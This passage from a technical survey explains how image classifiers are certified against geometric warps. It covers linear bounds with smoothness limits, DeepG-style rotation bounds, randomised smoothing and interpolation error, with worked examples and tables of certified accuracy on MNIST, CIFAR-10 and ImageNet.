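A smoothness limit rules out some combinations of pixel values. In an example adapted from the same paper, let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the second and third values in the row above, and suppose the correct label leads by

$$m = x_3 - x_2 - 0.125$$

The lead is 0.375 in the original picture. The intervals guarantee a lead of only 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.125, and a harmful field does exist. If the two source points each move half a pixel towards the other, they meet, and both pixels take the value 0.25.

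Now suppose that neighbouring displacements may differ by at most 0.25. Let $v$ and $w$ be the displacements of the second and third source points, with positive numbers pointing right. Two linear bounds connect them to the pixel values: $x_2 \le 0.125 + 0.25v$ and $x_3 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$. Therefore

$$m \;\ge\; 0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v \;=\; 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w - v) \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.0625 \;=\; 0.0625$$

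The lead stays positive, so the proof succeeds. The smallest lead that any allowed field can actually produce is 0.125, so the linear bounds are loose.

Ruoss's group tested this on 100 pictures from each dataset with two verifiers, the programs that carry the bounds through the network. DeepPoly is fast and uses linear bounds. Mixed-integer linear programming is slower but handles the network exactly if it has enough time. The MNIST network was trained on warped pictures, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained for provable resistance to noise.

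| Limit per axis (pixels) | Smoothness limit | MNIST, fast | MNIST, thorough | CIFAR-10, fast | CIFAR-10, thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 51% | 97% | 51% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 91% | 99% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.5 | None | 0% | 76% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 32% | 88% | 31% | 47% |

On MNIST, the thorough verifier certified far more pictures than the fast one under the same limits, so most of the fast verifier's failures came from loose bounds. Requiring the warps to be smooth also raises the number of certified pictures, because the proof then covers fewer warps.

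The CIFAR-10 rates are probably shares of the pictures the network labels correctly, which make up 43.6% of the test set, so a rate of 56% would correspond to a certified accuracy of about 24%. The rates can't be certified accuracies themselves, because those can't exceed 43.6%. The thorough verifier averaged 90 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture at 0.3 pixels without a smoothness limit, and 339 seconds with a limit of 0.1.

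### Bounds for rotations

Rotations move the corners too far for this method, so Ruoss's group recommend specialised ones. The best known is DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, so DeepG bounds each pixel's value by two straight lines in the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

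1. It rotates the picture by a sample of angles and fits a line below the sampled values of the pixel.
2. It calculates a limit, $\mathcal{L}$, on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into short pieces and checks the gap in the middle of each. Within a piece of width $h$, the gap can't be smaller than its middle value minus $\mathcal{L}h/2$. DeepG lowers the line if necessary to allow for this.

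For example, if the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree and each piece is 0.1 degrees wide, the gap can fall by at most 0.01 between the middle of a piece and its ends. The upper line works the same way. The method splits a wide range of angles into intervals and does a separate proof for each.

DeepG is precise but slow. Cohen's group replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Both versions certified 98% of the first 100 MNIST test pictures against rotations of up to 30 degrees, but the time per picture fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Part of the speedup came from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

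*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several straight pieces, which can follow a pixel's value more closely. With 6-degree intervals, it certified 91% of the same MNIST pictures, compared with 86% for Cohen's method. But Cohen's method is fast enough to use 1-degree intervals, which is how it reached 98%.

Other recent work covers more realistic movements. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds the effect of turning or moving a camera in three dimensions. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, it certified 25% of the MNIST cases, 7% of the CIFAR-10 cases and none of the German traffic-sign cases. The paper presents the traffic-sign result as further evidence that those networks lack robustness, but 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, which doesn't show that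 the network fails. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends such proofs to systems that control a machine from images, where several objects in view may move separately.

### Proofs from a random vote

Bounds become looser with every layer, which makes them hard to use on large networks. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Like the vote that Engstrom's group used, it returns the most common label among many randomly warped copies of the image. It also uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the image can be deformed with a guarantee that the label won't change.

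Suppose the random shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winning label gets a share of at least $p_A$, and every other label gets at most $p_B$. The same label then wins after any further shift no longer than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If $\sigma$ is 3 pixels and 90% of the copies are labelled "dog", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, and $R$ is about 3.8 pixels. With a majority of only 60%, $R$ is about 0.8 pixels.

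The formula works because a small shift hardly changes which copies the program is likely to draw. If an attacker shifts the picture by 3 pixels, the bell curve of random shifts moves by one standard deviation, and the old and new curves overlap heavily. Even if the network makes its errors on exactly the shifts whose probability has increased the most, "dog" still gets 61% of the vote.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network on its own. It also holds only with high probability, because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. *DeformRS* uses 100,000 copies per picture and allows a 0.1% chance of error.

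### The trouble with interpolation

The formula assumes that successive movements add up. If the attacker moves a picture and the program moves it again, the result must be the same as moving the original once by the sum of the two movements. Interpolation breaks this assumption. Take a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Moving every source point one pixel to the right gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, but moving it half a pixel twice gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0. Free-form warps don't add up exactly even without interpolation, which is why ADef's sum of fields is only an approximation.

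Li's group avoid the problem for shifts by rounding them to whole pixels and filling the border with a mirror image. For rotations, they use many small noise certificates instead of one large one. They rotate the original by a series of closely spaced angles, certify each rotated picture against noise of a certain Euclidean length, and prove that every rotation in between differs from one of these pictures by less than that length. This is practical only with very few parameters. A full field on CIFAR-10 has 2,048 numbers, and trying just two values for each would require $2^{2048}$ pictures.

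*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses two nested votes. The outer vote is over random rotations of the image. For each rotated copy, an inner vote over random noise makes the label resistant to interpolation error, as long as the error stays below a limit that the method estimates.

They also point out that most certificates for rotations start from the original picture, which a deployed system never receives. With noise this doesn't matter, because the original and altered pictures are within the same bound of each other. But rotating a picture back doesn't restore it exactly, so one of their methods calculates intervals for every original that could have produced the picture received. For 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, it certified that the label was the same as for the original.

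*DeformRS* adds the random movement to the attacker's before interpolating once, so the two movements add exactly. This assumes that the attacker controls only the warp's parameters and doesn't supply a finished image. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee is weaker, so its high figures below aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Pictures | Rotation up to | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
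|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, rerun by Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 65.0% | 2,390 s |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 65.0% | 7.6 s |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 37% | 144 s |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 70.6% | Usually under 200 s |
| *DeformRS* | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 91.8% | 12 s |
| Fischer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 22% | 174 s |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 63.6% | Usually under 200 s |
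| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 30° | 30.4% | About 200 to 2,000 s |
| *DeformRS* | ImageNet | 10° | 39.0% | Not reported |

The networks and training methods differ, so the differences in the table don't reflect only the quality of the proofs. Fischer's group also report 16% on ImageNet for 30 degrees, but they estimated the interpolation error there from random samples, so that figure covers only random attacks.

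### Do the proofs cover the attacks?

For free-form warps, the proofs cover the smallest budgets that attackers use. Ruoss's limit of 0.3 pixels per axis includes every field within Zhang and Wang's budget, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 24%. On MNIST, the longest displacement in ADef's successful fields averaged more than one pixel. For a network trained to be provably robust to noise, Ruoss's group could certify 95% of digits at 0.3 pixels but 13% at 0.9.

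*DeformRS* also certifies full deformation fields, with a limit on their Euclidean length. It certified about 42% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a length of 10, which is just enough to move every pixel by 0.3 pixels. For that result, it used random fields with a standard deviation of 0.7 in coordinates from −1 to 1, or about 11 pixels along each axis. Such noise scrambles most shapes, so the classifier probably relied heavily on colour. On MNIST, which has no colour, the same noise left certified accuracy at about 11%, close to guessing, even for a length of 1.

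The proofs for larger movements usually cover one kind at a time. Li's group certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures against shifts of up to 20 pixels with mirrored borders, well beyond Engstrom's 3 pixels, but they didn't certify rotations and shifts together. Under its weaker assumption about the attacker, *DeformRS* certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures against combinations of rotations of up to 10 degrees, changes in size of up to 20% and shifts of up to about 5 pixels.

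Li's group also combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with changes in brightness and added noise, and reached a certified accuracy of 55.2% on CIFAR-10. The noise had a Euclidean length of at most 0.05, while changing every pixel value by the usual 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7. The proof is therefore far from covering the composition attacker that Rowe's group tested.

Certifying a classifier can also make it much less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the classifier that Li's group certified against rotations labelled 46.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Under the group's strongest rotation attacks, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 37.8% for the certified classifier and 37.0% for the undefended one. A network trained with Engstrom's worst-of-10 method was 52.8% accurate under a grid search that also included shifts,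 but it has no guarantee for angles between the grid points.
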